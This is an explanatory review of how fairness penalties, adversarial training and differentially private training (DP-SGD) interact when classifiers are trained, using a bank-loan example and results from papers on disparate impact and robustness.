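# Training one model for fairness, adversarial robustness and privacy at once

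## The three goals and how each changes training

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Ordinary training adjusts the classifier's parameters to make its average error on a set of labelled examples as small as possible. People who deploy classifiers often have other goals too. Three with large research literatures are fairness between groups of people, robustness against inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake, and privacy for the people whose records are in the training data.

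A bank might train a classifier on past loans to decide who gets the next one. Its lawyers want the classifier to treat men and women alike (fairness). Its fraud team wants to stop applicants from turning a refusal into an approval by slightly misstating a few numbers on the form (adversarial robustness). Its past customers don't want anyone to be able to work out from the classifier's behaviour that they once borrowed there (privacy). Researchers have a method for each goal, and each method changes training differently. Training for one goal may help or harm the other two, and any harm may be inherent or may come from how the bank did the training.

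Researchers seldom have access to a bank's files, so they usually use the Adult dataset instead. It has about 45,000 usable US census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

### Fairness

Training for fairness starts with choosing what to equalise. Suppose the bank tests its classifier on ten people from group A and ten from group B, and it knows whether each person later repaid.

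| | A, repays | A, defaults | B, repays | B, defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Declined | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The demographic parity gap compares approval rates between groups, regardless of who repays. The bank approves 6 of 10 people in group A and 3 of 10 in group B, a gap of 30 percentage points. The equal opportunity gap compares approval rates only among people who repay. The bank approves 5 of 6 such people in group A (83%) and 2 of 4 in group B (50%), a gap of 33 points. The accuracy gap compares how often the classifier is correct. It is correct for 8 of 10 people in group A and 7 of 10 in group B, a gap of 10 points.

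The equal opportunity measure comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, who thought demographic parity flawed on two counts. It lets a bank approve good borrowers in one group and bad borrowers in the other, so long as the percentages match. It also rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups repay at different rates. Both complaints are easy to check on the twenty people:

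| Classifier | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 30 | 33 | 10 |
| Perfect foresight | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Also approves three more of B's defaulters | 0 | 33 | 40 |
| Also approves B's other two repayers and one more defaulter | 0 | −17 | 0 |

The last two classifiers both reach perfect parity. One leaves the equal opportunity gap unchanged, and the other reverses it, putting group A's good borrowers at a disadvantage. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) prove more generally that when the parity gap is exactly zero, the equal opportunity gap can take any value from −100 to +100 points, even if both groups repay at the same rate. Readers can therefore infer very little about one gap from a study that reports only the other.

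Parity can still be a reasonable target. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) point out in *Fairness Constraints* that the labels may themselves record biased past decisions, whereas equal opportunity assumes the labels are correct. When there is good reason to distrust them, equal approval rates may be the more sensible target. Zafar and colleagues agree that parity can mislead when the labels are reliable.

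To train for parity, the bank needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the parameters change. Approval rates do not: after a tiny adjustment to the classifier, usually nobody's decision is different. Zafar and colleagues therefore use the covariance between group membership and each person's signed distance from the decision boundary (positive on the approval side):

(1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄) × d(xᵢ)

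Here N is the number of people, zᵢ is 1 for someone in group A and 0 for someone in group B, z̄ is the average of the zᵢ, and d(xᵢ) is the distance. If we replace the distance with 1 for "approved" and 0 for "declined" to see what the covariance measures, the covariance for the twenty people is then (6 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5)/20 = 0.075, a quarter of the parity gap of 0.30. Zafar and colleagues minimise the ordinary loss (the number that measures the classifier's error) while keeping the covariance between −c and +c. They note that the same problem can also be written with a penalty added to the loss, which is the form most later work uses.

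A fairness penalty has to limit the covariance in both directions, through an absolute value, a square or a pair of limits. *Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025) credits its penalty to Zafar and colleagues but prints it as a weight times the signed covariance, with no absolute value. Minimising that expression can push the covariance below zero. If the bank swapped the groups' approval rates, the covariance would be −0.075 and the total loss would go down, so the formula rewards reversing the gap more than closing it. If the bank coded group B as 1 instead, the same formula would widen the original gap. Rivas and Frank square the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities.

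All of these are proxies for what counts, the gap in decisions on test data. Zafar and colleagues found the link between covariance and approval rates by experiment but could not derive it. Rivas and Frank say that their limit on average probabilities does not formally limit the gap in final yes-or-no decisions.

### Robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. For the bank it might be an application with the working hours rounded up a little, which wins an approval that the honest form would not have won. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as two nested problems:

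minimise over θ: the average of ( maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

Here θ is the classifier's parameters, x is a record, y is its true label, L is the loss, and S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The inner problem is to find the change in S that increases the loss most for each record. The outer problem is to choose parameters that keep the loss small under these changes. If S contains only δ = 0, this is ordinary training.

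For a neural network the inner problem has no neat solution, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent:

1. Start from the real record, or from a random point within the permitted distance of it.
2. Compute how the loss would respond to a change in each field of the input.
3. Move every field a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If a field has gone past the limit, pull it back to the limit.
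5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

Adversarial training then updates the parameters as usual, using the altered records. The next update requires newly altered records, because a change that caused an error with the old parameters may not cause one with the new parameters.

An earlier version that needs less computation is still common. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered each record in a single step of the full permitted size and trained on a weighted mix of the two losses, α × (loss on the clean record) + (1 − α) × (loss on the altered one). Their first guess for α, 0.5, worked, so they didn't tune it. On handwritten digits, their network's error on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

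That second figure is an error rate against their own one-step attack. Robust accuracy, the share of altered inputs that a classifier still gets right, means little without the attack and its size. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that projected gradient descent is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses were nearly the same. This is decent evidence for the two image datasets they tried, but it isn't a proof, and a measured robust accuracy is still an upper bound that a better attack could lower.

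The set S needs more thought for a bank than for photographs, because a category such as marital status can't change by 3% the way a pixel's brightness can. In their income classifier, Rivas and Frank let the attack alter only six numerical fields, including years of education and weekly hours, and freeze the 96 yes-or-no columns that encode things like occupation and marital status. Even so, the six fields include age, which an applicant can't alter, and the limit is in standardised units that don't correspond to anything an applicant could plausibly do. Rivas and Frank describe the set-up as a controlled study of mechanism and don't claim that the attacks are realistic.

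The stated strength of the training attack in this experiment can mislead. Its nominal limit is 0.3, but it takes ten steps of 0.01 from the clean record, so it can move at most 0.10. Rivas and Frank disclose this, and their final tests use a separate attack that can cover the full distance. Anyone comparing two papers that both trained "at 0.3" would want to check how far each training attack could move.

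### Privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the result of training. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, state it for two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

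Pr(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) in S) + δ

These symbols are separate from the S and δ in the robustness formula. A smaller ε gives a stronger privacy guarantee. With ε = 1, the multiplier is about 2.7, so an outcome that has a 2% chance without a customer's record has at most about a 5.4% chance with it, plus δ. δ should be smaller than one divided by the number of records.

The usual way to keep the promise is DP-SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent. In the ordinary routine the computer takes a random batch of records, computes a gradient for each (the direction and size of the parameter change that would alter that record's loss fastest), averages the gradients and takes a small step to reduce the loss. DP-SGD alters what happens between computing the gradients and taking the step:

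1. Clip. Multiply each record's gradient g by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its length and C a fixed limit.
2. Average the clipped gradients.
3. Add random noise whose size is proportional to C, since C is now the most that any single record can contribute to the sum.

With C = 1, clipping shrinks a gradient of length 4 to length 1 but leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged. Clipping therefore most reduces the influence of the records that the classifier currently fits worst, which is how it starts to disadvantage smaller groups.

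Some papers misprint the clipping factor. The correct step multiplies the gradient by min(1, C/‖g‖), as Cresswell (2025) writes it in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*. Abadi and colleagues write it equivalently as division by max(1, ‖g‖/C). Pawelczyk and colleagues instead print multiplication by max(1, C/‖g‖), which would leave the gradient of length 4 unchanged and double the one of length 0.5. This is almost certainly a typo, but code that followed it would put no upper limit on any record's influence, so the privacy guarantee would not hold.

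Each training step weakens the privacy guarantee, so ε grows as training goes on. The reported ε also depends partly on how tight a bound one can prove. Abadi and colleagues give an example with 10,000 steps, each on about 1% of the data. The best earlier accounting method gave an ε of about 9.34, while theirs gave 1.26 for the same run with the same noise.

DP-SGD leaves the loss function unchanged and modifies the optimiser, the routine that turns the loss into parameter updates. Privacy therefore has no weighted term of its own in the loss, although papers in this area often speak of three "regularisers". The bank can build a loss from the fairness penalty and the altered records, then minimise it with DP-SGD. The three changes act at different points in the computation, where they can interfere with each other. Their strengths, set by a penalty weight, a perturbation radius and a noise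 level, also don't share a scale.

The guarantee applies to the training procedure. To find out what a finished classifier reveals about its training data, researchers attack it, and the standard attack is membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. One player trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to show the other player a record from the training data or a fresh one. The second player, who can query the model, has to say which it was.

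Carlini and colleagues show why accuracy is a bad way to score membership inference attacks, which guess whether a record was in the training data. One attack might identify 0.1% of customers with certainty and guess at random about the rest, while another is right about each customer 50.05% of the time. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but the first seriously harms some customers and the second is useless. In their own test on an image classifier, a simple attack that labels the records with the lowest loss as members was 60% accurate. When it was allowed to wrongly label only one non-member in a thousand, it found no members. They recommend reporting how many members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate, and recent work such as *LeakBoost* (2026) does so.

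Cresswell notes that an unsuccessful attack doesn't show that a system is safe, because a stronger one may exist. Differential privacy also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but its bound may greatly overstate what any real attack could reveal.

### Words with several meanings

Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from two words that are used in different senses. One is "fairness", which may refer to the predictions that protected groups receive, as in the parity and equal opportunity gaps, or to how accurate the classifier is for each group. In image research it often has a third meaning. Rivas and Frank observe that "fair" adversarial training for images usually equalises performance across output classes, so that the classifier recognises cats as reliably as lorries. For the bank, the output classes are "will repay" and "will default", and the protected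 groups are men and women. A classifier could be equally accurate about repayers and defaulters and still treat women badly.

Even careful work mixes different meanings of fairness. Cresswell defines unfairness as an accuracy gap between groups of people, but then counts uneven accuracy across classes as one way adversarial training harms fairness. The class results may well be a sign of gaps between groups of people, but they don't measure those gaps.

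"Privacy" can mean the formal guarantee or the leakage that a particular attack detects. For chatbots, it can also mean what Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) call privacy awareness in *The Tug of War Within*: the share of sensitive requests, such as one for a stranger's home address, that a language model handles properly, usually by declining. They explicitly distinguish this from protecting training data. A chatbot could refuse every such request and still reveal through its behaviour which documents it was trained on. Training with DP-SGD, in turn, would not necessarily stop a chatbot from helping a stalker who supplies the personal details himself. Language models can also leak more than one kind of information, and *Decomposed Trust* (2025) reports leakage of training data separately from leakage of personal information. A finding that "privacy hurts fairness" in a chatbot may therefore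 concern a different property from the same finding in an income classifier.

### Side effects, conflicts and the frontier

If the bank trains with DP-SGD alone and its parity gap widens, the wider gap is a side effect, because a method for one property has changed another that nobody was training for. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, call these side effects "unintended interactions" and stress that they can be helpful or harmful. If the bank trains with DP-SGD and a fairness penalty together, the two methods conflict when the penalty closes less of the gap than it would alone, or when the pair lowers accuracy more than either method does by itself.

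*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) uses a narrower definition, under which two defences conflict when one relies on a weakness that the other removes, or when the later one overrides what the earlier one did. Its clearest example involves a defence outside the three goals. Some owners plant a hidden trigger in a model to mark it as theirs, and adversarial training tends to remove the trigger.

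Measuring a side effect takes two models, one from ordinary training and one with the method added. Testing for a conflict between two methods takes four: neither method, each alone, and both. With three goals, the full comparison takes eight models, and varying the methods' strengths or repeating runs to check for luck adds more. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) looked at eleven existing software libraries and found none that covered security, privacy and fairness together. This gap may partly explain why so many studies stop at two models. A side effect doesn't imply a conflict. For example, private training might widen the parity gap, and a fairness penalty might then close it without additional drawbacks.

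The Pareto frontier helps show whether a loss on one goal is avoidable. The bank can plot each classifier it has trained on a graph, with accuracy on the vertical axis and the parity gap on the horizontal axis. Suppose one classifier has 85% accuracy and a gap of 18 points, another 83% and 8 points, and a third 80% and 2 points. Moving between these three means giving up accuracy for a smaller gap, or the reverse. A fourth, at 81% and 10 points, is worse than the second on both measures. The frontier is the line through the classifiers that no other classifier beats in this way. Adding robust accuracy and leakage makes it a surface in four dimensions, but the idea is the same. If the fourth classifier came from private training, the bank can't yet attribute its poor results to privacy. It first has to check whether another private classifier would do better.

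An experiment shows only the frontier of the models that researchers trained, and a better method can push that frontier outwards. Zafar and colleagues can claim more because their optimisation problem is convex, so a solver can find its true optimum. However, their guarantee covers the training loss and the covariance, not accuracy and approval rates on new people. Rivas and Frank trained at five settings of their fairness limit and use "frontier" for the path through those five points, disclaiming any wider optimality. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, uses "frontier" for fundamental limits on the privacy, usefulness and fairness that any method could achieve. That is a far stronger claim, which a curve through a handful of trained models cannot establish.

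## Private training: its cost to smaller groups and to robustness

Suppose the bank trains its model with DP-SGD and adds nothing for fairness or robustness. The model will probably lose some accuracy, because clipping and noise distort every training step. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) were the first to show that, in a neural network, this loss can be far larger for some groups than for others.

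### The first demonstration

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a network to tell men from women in photographs, using 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. Private training, with a target ε below 10, reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, put the accuracy gap at about 12 percentage points in their review of earlier work.

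That figure needs some caution. The test set had 5,000 faces in the same proportions, so only about 83 were darker-skinned, and a single error changes that group's accuracy by 1.2 points. The darker faces also came from a different photo collection, so some of the network's errors on them may have been due to the unfamiliar kind of picture.

In a second experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained models to classify tweets as positive or negative. They used 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, and compared an ordinary model with two private ones, at ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99. All the models were almost perfect on the standard tweets, but the private ones lost much more accuracy than the ordinary one on the African-American English tweets. The task was artificial, though, because 90% of the tweets had been given an emoji that depended on both sentiment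 and dialect, to speed up training. The models therefore mostly had to learn the meanings of a few emojis, some of which were rare. This makes the experiment decent evidence that private training is bad at picking up rare signals, but weak evidence about the effect of dialect itself.

The clearest numbers come from an experiment on handwritten digits, which compares output classes rather than groups of people. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the number of training images of "8" from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged. With ordinary training, the model classified 97% of the "8"s and 99% of the "2"s correctly. Private training at ε = 6.23 lowered accuracy on the "8"s by 20 points, to 77%, and on the "2"s by one point, to 98%.

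Even in the 2019 experiments, group size did not fully explain which groups private training harmed. In a fourth task, on photographs of plants and animals, reptiles were fairly rare, but the private model still recognised them well. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues, 2022) also points to counterexamples from Xu and colleagues (2021), who linked the harm to groups with large gradients, whether or not those groups were small.

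### How clipping and noise do the damage

Suppose a batch of the bank's records has 90 from group A, which the classifier already fits fairly well, and 10 from group B, which it fits badly. Each A record has a gradient of length 0.5 and each B record a gradient of length 4. The lengths add up to 45 for A and 40 for B, so group B supplies 47% of the total with only 10% of the records. Large errors produce long gradients, which is how ordinary training improves its fit to a group it fits badly. Clipping at a limit of 1 leaves A's gradients unchanged but shortens each of B's to length 1, so B's total falls to 10 and its share to 18%.

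Adding lengths like this ignores direction. Suppose A's gradients all point east and B's all point north. Before clipping, the sum is 45 east and 40 north, which points about 42° north of east. After clipping, it is 45 east and 10 north, which points about 13° north of east. Clipping shortens the sum from 60 to 46 and turns it 29° towards the direction that suits group A.

Esipova and colleagues call this turn gradient misalignment and argue that it causes most of the harm. The turn is repeatedly towards the majority, so the errors build up over many steps. A larger learning rate can make up for a step that is too short, and much of the noise cancels over many steps because it has no preferred direction.

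To test this, they separated clipping's two effects and trained two networks without noise. One took steps in the original direction but with the clipped length, and the other took steps of the original length in the clipped direction. On digits with few "8"s, the network with clipped lengths got 93.5% of the "8"s right, and the one with clipped directions got 84.1%. On the "2"s, the scores were 99.0% and 96.8%.

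Noise still matters, but this test left it out. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had tried clipping and noise separately, and each alone lowered accuracy on "8" only from 97% to 93%. Together they lowered it to 77%. Their settings help explain why. A batch of 256 images had two or three "8"s. Clipping limited each image's gradient to length 1, so the "8"s could contribute at most 2 or 3 to the summed gradient, while the other images could contribute up to about 250. The noise along any one direction had a standard deviation of 0.8, which is negligible next to 250 but not next to 2 or 3. Without clipping, the gradients of the "8"s were long enough to outweigh the noise, but there would be no privacy guarantee.

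Noise can also hurt one group more than another for reasons unrelated to clipping. Esipova and colleagues build on a formula from Tran and colleagues (2021), in which the extra loss that noise causes group a in one step is approximately

(η²/2) × Tr(Hₐ) × C² × σ²

Here η is the learning rate, C the clipping limit, σ the noise level, and Tr(Hₐ) the total curvature of the group's loss, or how sharply the loss bends as the parameters change. The same random noise increases the loss more for a group whose loss bends sharply.

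If direction is the main problem, the obvious remedy is to shrink every gradient by the same factor. In the example, multiplying everything by 1/4 gives 11.25 east and 10 north, which points exactly where the original sum did. No gradient is longer than 1, so the privacy guarantee holds with the same amount of noise. But the sum now has length 15 instead of 46, so the noise is about three times larger relative to it. Esipova and colleagues adjust the factor during training, using a noisy count of how many gradients are too long, and clip the few that still exceed the limit. They compared this with ordinary training and standard DP-SGD on two image datasets, with ε = 5.90 for the digits and ε = 2.49 for the faces:

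| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | DP-SGD | Uniform scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit "2" | 98.0 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| Digit "8" (about 1% of the data) | 84.3 | 26.3 | 65.5 |
| Faces without glasses | 95.8 | 86.5 | 94.2 |
| Faces with glasses | 89.7 | 74.0 | 84.5 |

These results are better evidence for the misalignment account than the split test is, because accuracy recovered even though the noise was still present. Unlike methods that treat the groups' gradients differently, this one also doesn't need group labels. Even with this method, private training still lowers accuracy by 19 points on the "8"s and 6 points on the "2"s.

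### Whether better training avoids the harm

The two experiments on digits were set up almost identically. Both cut "8" to about 1% of the data, trained for 60 passes through the data with a clipping limit of 1 and a noise level of 0.8, and ended with an ε of about 6. Yet the private model's accuracy on "8" was 77% in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment and 26% in Esipova and colleagues'. The experiments used different networks and differed in other details that neither team was studying. If such details can change accuracy by 51 points, a single private model is poor evidence of how much accuracy a small group must lose under private training.

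Berrada and colleagues took this line of work much further. They argue that earlier private models treated groups unequally largely because the models were inaccurate, and they set out to build accurate ones. They started with large image networks already trained on millions or billions of non-private pictures, then fine-tuned them with DP-SGD. They used batches of up to 262,144 images and averaged the parameters over the course of training.

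At ε = 8, the private model for CheXpert, a set of 224,000 chest X-rays, had an AUC of 89.24%, against 89.97% for the same network without privacy. (AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with a condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it.) On MIMIC-CXR, another X-ray collection, the AUC was 79.53% with privacy and 81.14% without. On ImageNet, a standard set of everyday photographs, private accuracy was 88.5%, 1.4 points below the non-private figure.

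They then compared each patient group's AUC with the overall AUC on MIMIC-CXR, over 20 training runs. They grouped patients by age, sex, race and insurance, and by some combinations of these. On average, the gaps were about the same with and without privacy. With privacy, the largest gap was wider across races and between the sexes, but narrower across ages and types of insurance. Overall, private training looks roughly as fair as ordinary training, which is far better than the earlier results suggested.

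To test the accuracy argument directly, Berrada and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their ordinary network reached 93% accuracy and their private one 81%, with wider gaps between classes in the private one. When they stopped ordinary training early, at about 80%, the network did about as badly on its worst class as the private one did. So when classes are of equal size, private training seems to add no unfairness beyond that of any equally inaccurate model. The bank, however, would be choosing between the private model and the 93% one, so it would still face the wider gaps if it chose privacy.

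The argument does not hold for very small classes. When Berrada and colleagues kept only 10% of the cat pictures, about 500, the private network was about 75% accurate overall but never predicted "cat". Cars are easier to recognise, and cutting the car pictures to 25% did not especially hurt accuracy on them. At 10%, however, private models did much worse on cars than ordinary models with the same overall accuracy.

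The way DP-SGD meets the privacy guarantee is a more likely cause of this harm than the definition of differential privacy. The definition protects records one at a time. Removing k records can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^(kε), ignoring δ. At ε = 8, that factor is already about 3,000 for a single record. The definition alone therefore doesn't explain why a model would fail to learn from 500 pictures of cats, and a better algorithm might learn more from them.

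By the same arithmetic, a guarantee of ε = 8 is weak. Berrada and colleagues acknowledge that it guarantees almost no protection against membership inference. It does stop an attacker from reliably picking the right record out of 18 or more equally likely candidates. They report that their fairness results also hold at smaller ε, with somewhat lower accuracy. The guarantee doesn't cover the images used for pretraining. Private fine-tuning on CheXpert at ε = 8 also took 42 hours of computing on a specialised chip, compared with about one hour without privacy.

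A proof that the harm has a limit would be worth more than any number of good examples. Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, have one for simple classifiers. Privacy noise moves the classifier's parameters, but a person's decision changes only if the move is large compared with that person's margin, the distance between the score for the correct label and the best score for any other. Few decisions change in a group whose members mostly have large margins. Combining this with a limit on how far the noise can move the parameters gives, with high probability,

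|Fₖ(private) − Fₖ(ordinary)| ≤ constant × χₖ × √p / (n × ε)

Fₖ is how much better or worse group k does than the whole population on the chosen fairness measure. χₖ is large when many people have small margins. The model has p parameters and n training records, and the constant includes some logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of records halves the possible harm.

At ε = 1, the bound for demographic parity was 9.75 points on a dataset of 182,339 celebrity photographs and 0.26 points on one of about 1.5 million census records. The bounds became informative only above roughly 100,000 records, more than twice the size of the Adult dataset. They also limit only how much the private model's fairness can differ from that of the ordinary model, which may itself be unfair.

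A larger gap separates this theorem from the experiments. Mangold and colleagues calculated these figures for logistic regression with at most 39 features, which they made private by adding noise to the finished parameters. They also prove a version for DP-SGD, but it assumes that gradients are never long enough to need clipping. The theorem therefore covers harm from noise but not from clipping, which Esipova and colleagues blame most. It also requires a loss with a single, well-defined minimum, which neural networks don't have.

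De Oliveira and colleagues (2023) proposed a more practical way out. Researchers had usually chosen settings such as the learning rate to suit an ordinary model and then reused them for the private one. Perhaps the harm would go away if they tuned the private model separately. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested this at ε = 5 on six datasets, with small networks and up to 384 combinations of settings for each. They counted only statistically significant changes. The "reused settings" columns below compare the private model with the ordinary one, and the "after tuning" columns show what tuning for accuracy then did:

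| Dataset and task | Accuracy gap, reused settings | Accuracy gap, after tuning | Parity gap, reused settings | Parity gap, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Wider | Narrowed | Wider | Harm removed |
| LSAC (bar exam) | No change | Narrowed | No change | No change |
| Compas (re-arrest) | Wider | Harm removed | No change | No change |
| ACSEmployment (having a job) | No change | No change | Wider | No change |
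| CelebA (gender from faces) | Wider | No change | No change | No change |
| MNIST (digits) | Wider | No change | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Tuning raised accuracy on all six datasets, but on only one did it stop private training from widening the accuracy gap. The two fairness measures also often give conflicting results. On ACSEmployment, for example, someone who checked only the accuracy gap would conclude that private training had done no harm.

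Demelius and colleagues found that settings with higher accuracy tended to have smaller accuracy gaps, which fits the argument of Berrada and colleagues. But tuning a small network evidently isn't enough, since it didn't reduce the accuracy gap for faces with glasses in CelebA, even though there are thousands of them. The X-ray models were also pretrained, which may explain the different result.

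Tuning also leaks some private information, because every trial run trains on the same records and the choice between runs can reveal something about them. The stated ε of 5 doesn't include this leak. Demelius and colleagues cite evidence that it is small in practice, but a bank that promises its customers a particular ε would have to account for it.

They also retested the uniform scaling method of Esipova and colleagues. It significantly narrowed the accuracy gap on two of the six datasets with reused settings and on two with tuned settings, and only CelebA was in both pairs. The method seldom made things worse, so it's reasonable to try, but the large gains in the original experiments depended partly on the settings.

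### Adversarial examples

Private training may also make a classifier easier to fool, though there is less evidence for this. In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) found that private models may be more vulnerable to adversarial examples than ordinary ones. Zhang and Bu (2022) found that private models can be robust with suitable settings, particularly when they start from a pretrained network. In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) summarise both results and try to explain the vulnerability.

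Private training could plausibly raise or lower a classifier's adversarial robustness. Clipping and noise are each standard ways to stabilize ordinary training, so they might make the classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input. But the noise stays in the trained parameters, where an attacker could exploit it.

The robustness of private models is also hard to measure. If the loss is very flat or very jagged around a record, projected gradient descent can miss a nearby adversarial example because the gradient doesn't reliably point toward it. Researchers call this gradient masking, and Boenisch and colleagues (2021) raised it as a concern for private models. A private model that withstands a gradient attack may therefore not be robust, and a good way to check is to run attacks that don't use the model's own gradients.

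### The feature-to-noise ratio

Xu and Chen try to explain the harm to small groups and the loss of robustness together. They study a small two-layer neural network that classifies idealised images made of two patches. One patch contains a feature that identifies the class, and the other contains random clutter. Each class has a common feature and a rare one. For example, cats might usually have pointed ears and occasionally folded ones.

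Their central quantity is the feature-to-noise ratio, F = ‖u‖/σₙ, where ‖u‖ is the size of the feature and σₙ is the standard deviation of the privacy noise. For each combination of class and feature, they prove that with high probability

test loss ≤ (a term that vanishes with training) + O(1/(√n × γ × Λ)) + O(m/(Λ × γ × F))

O(…) means "at most some fixed multiple of". γ is the combination's share of the training data, n is the number of training records, and m is the number of filters per class in the network. Λ is a clipping factor equal to C/(‖u‖ + σₚ√d), where σₚ is the size of the clutter and d is the number of values in a patch. The middle term is the usual error from limited data. The last term is the error added by private training, which grows when a feature is faint, few records have it, or clipping is severe.

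In Xu and Chen's simulation, the most favoured combination has a feature of size 4 and 44% of the data, while the least favoured has a feature of size 0.5 and 11% of the data. With σₚ = 0.2 and d = 100, σₚ√d is 2, so the privacy penalty is proportional to (‖u‖ + 2)/(γ × ‖u‖). This is 3.4 for the most favoured combination and 45 for the least favoured, about 13 times as much. The simulated losses generally rose with the noise, and the gaps between the combinations widened.

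An upper bound alone can't prove that one group does worse than another, since both might do much better than their bounds. Xu and Chen therefore add a lower bound on the expected loss. Its privacy term is at least a fixed multiple of dσₚ²/(γF²), so it also grows for faint and rare features. But the bound also subtracts a term of order 1/(γ√n), which can cancel the rest when data are scarce. To prove a gap, the lower bound for the weak combination would have to exceed the upper bound for the strong one, which is impossible to check because the constants are unspecified. The theory offers a plausible mechanism for the gap but doesn't predict its size.

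For robustness, Xu and Chen offer only an upper bound. Under attack, the loss is at most the bound above plus

O((TC/m + √(Td) × σₙ/m + √d × σ₀) × ζ × d^(1−1/p))

T is the number of training steps, ζ the size of the attack, σ₀ the spread of the starting parameters, and p the way of measuring the attack's size. The term with σₙ comes from the fresh noise that each step adds to the parameters. This noise accumulates like a random walk, so its total length grows with √T. When the parameter vectors are longer, a small change in the input can change the output more.

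This doesn't prove that privacy reduces robustness, because an upper bound can rise without the quantity it bounds rising. A proof would need a lower bound for the private model that exceeds an upper bound for the ordinary one, and Xu and Chen don't have that. Setting the noise to zero also leaves the term TC/m, and at a fixed noise level this term grows faster with training than the noise term does.

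The point about longer parameter vectors also has a weakness. In this network, doubling every parameter doubles every output, so the highest-scoring class stays the same for every input, attacked or not, and robust accuracy doesn't change. Robust accuracy should therefore depend on the parameter vector's feature-to-noise ratio rather than its length.

The experiments on real images don't settle the matter. Xu and Chen trained privately at ε = 3 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. To weaken the features, they surrounded each picture with a plain border and shrank it back to its original size, which made the object smaller. They attacked the results with projected gradient descent, allowing each pixel to change by 4/255 of its range:

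| Amount of border | 0% | 26% | 50% | 62% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, accuracy | 97% | 97% | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| MNIST, robust accuracy | 95% | 89% | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 58% | 54% | 51% | 48% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The fall on MNIST from 95% to 1% is large, but every model in the table is private, and tiny digits might be just as easy to attack after ordinary training. The bank would want the same rows for a non-private network. A steeper fall with privacy than without it would support the theory. The robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 start too close to zero to show much either way.

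Another test varied the number of training images of the digit "5" while keeping 3,000 of every other digit. With 3,000 "5"s, the private network got 97% of them right, with or without an attack. With 100, it got 71% right without an attack and 60% with one. When "5" was rare, the network was less accurate on it and lost more accuracy to the attack, as the theory would predict. Again, there is no ordinary model for comparison.

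### When pretraining helps less

Xu and Chen also question how far the good results with pretrained models will carry over. In their theory, the fine-tuning data have the same features as the pretraining data, but rotated by an angle θ. A larger θ means a higher loss at the start of fine-tuning. More training steps can reduce that loss, but for a fixed ε, they require more noise per step. If θ is large enough, the pretrained network can start from a worse position than a randomly initialized one.

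They tested this by pretraining on upright images and then fine-tuning privately on rotated ones. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 (a widely used image network) was 91% accurate with no rotation, 66% at 22.5°, 43% at 45° and 37% at 67.5°. A smaller network's accuracy fell from 70% to 49%, so the ResNet started well ahead of it and ended well behind. On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 99% to 94%.

Part of the drop on CIFAR-10 may come from something other than privacy. Xu and Chen made the fine-tuning set from a portion of CIFAR-10's test images, of which there are only 10,000. A ResNet fine-tuned without privacy on so few rotated pictures might also do poorly, but they don't report that comparison. Turning a picture by 45° also differs from rotating its features by 45° as the theory defines it.

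Berrada and colleagues pretrained on 14 million photographs of everyday objects and fine-tuned on more than 200,000 chest X-rays. The shift from photographs to X-rays seems much bigger than a rotation, yet training privately lowered AUC on CheXpert by less than one point. The two results are compatible if a broad enough pretraining set supplies features that are useful almost anywhere, or if enough private data can make up for poorly suited pretraining. Neither experiment used tables of loan records, so the bank would have to run its own comparison, with and without privacy, before it relied on pretraining to protect its smaller groups.

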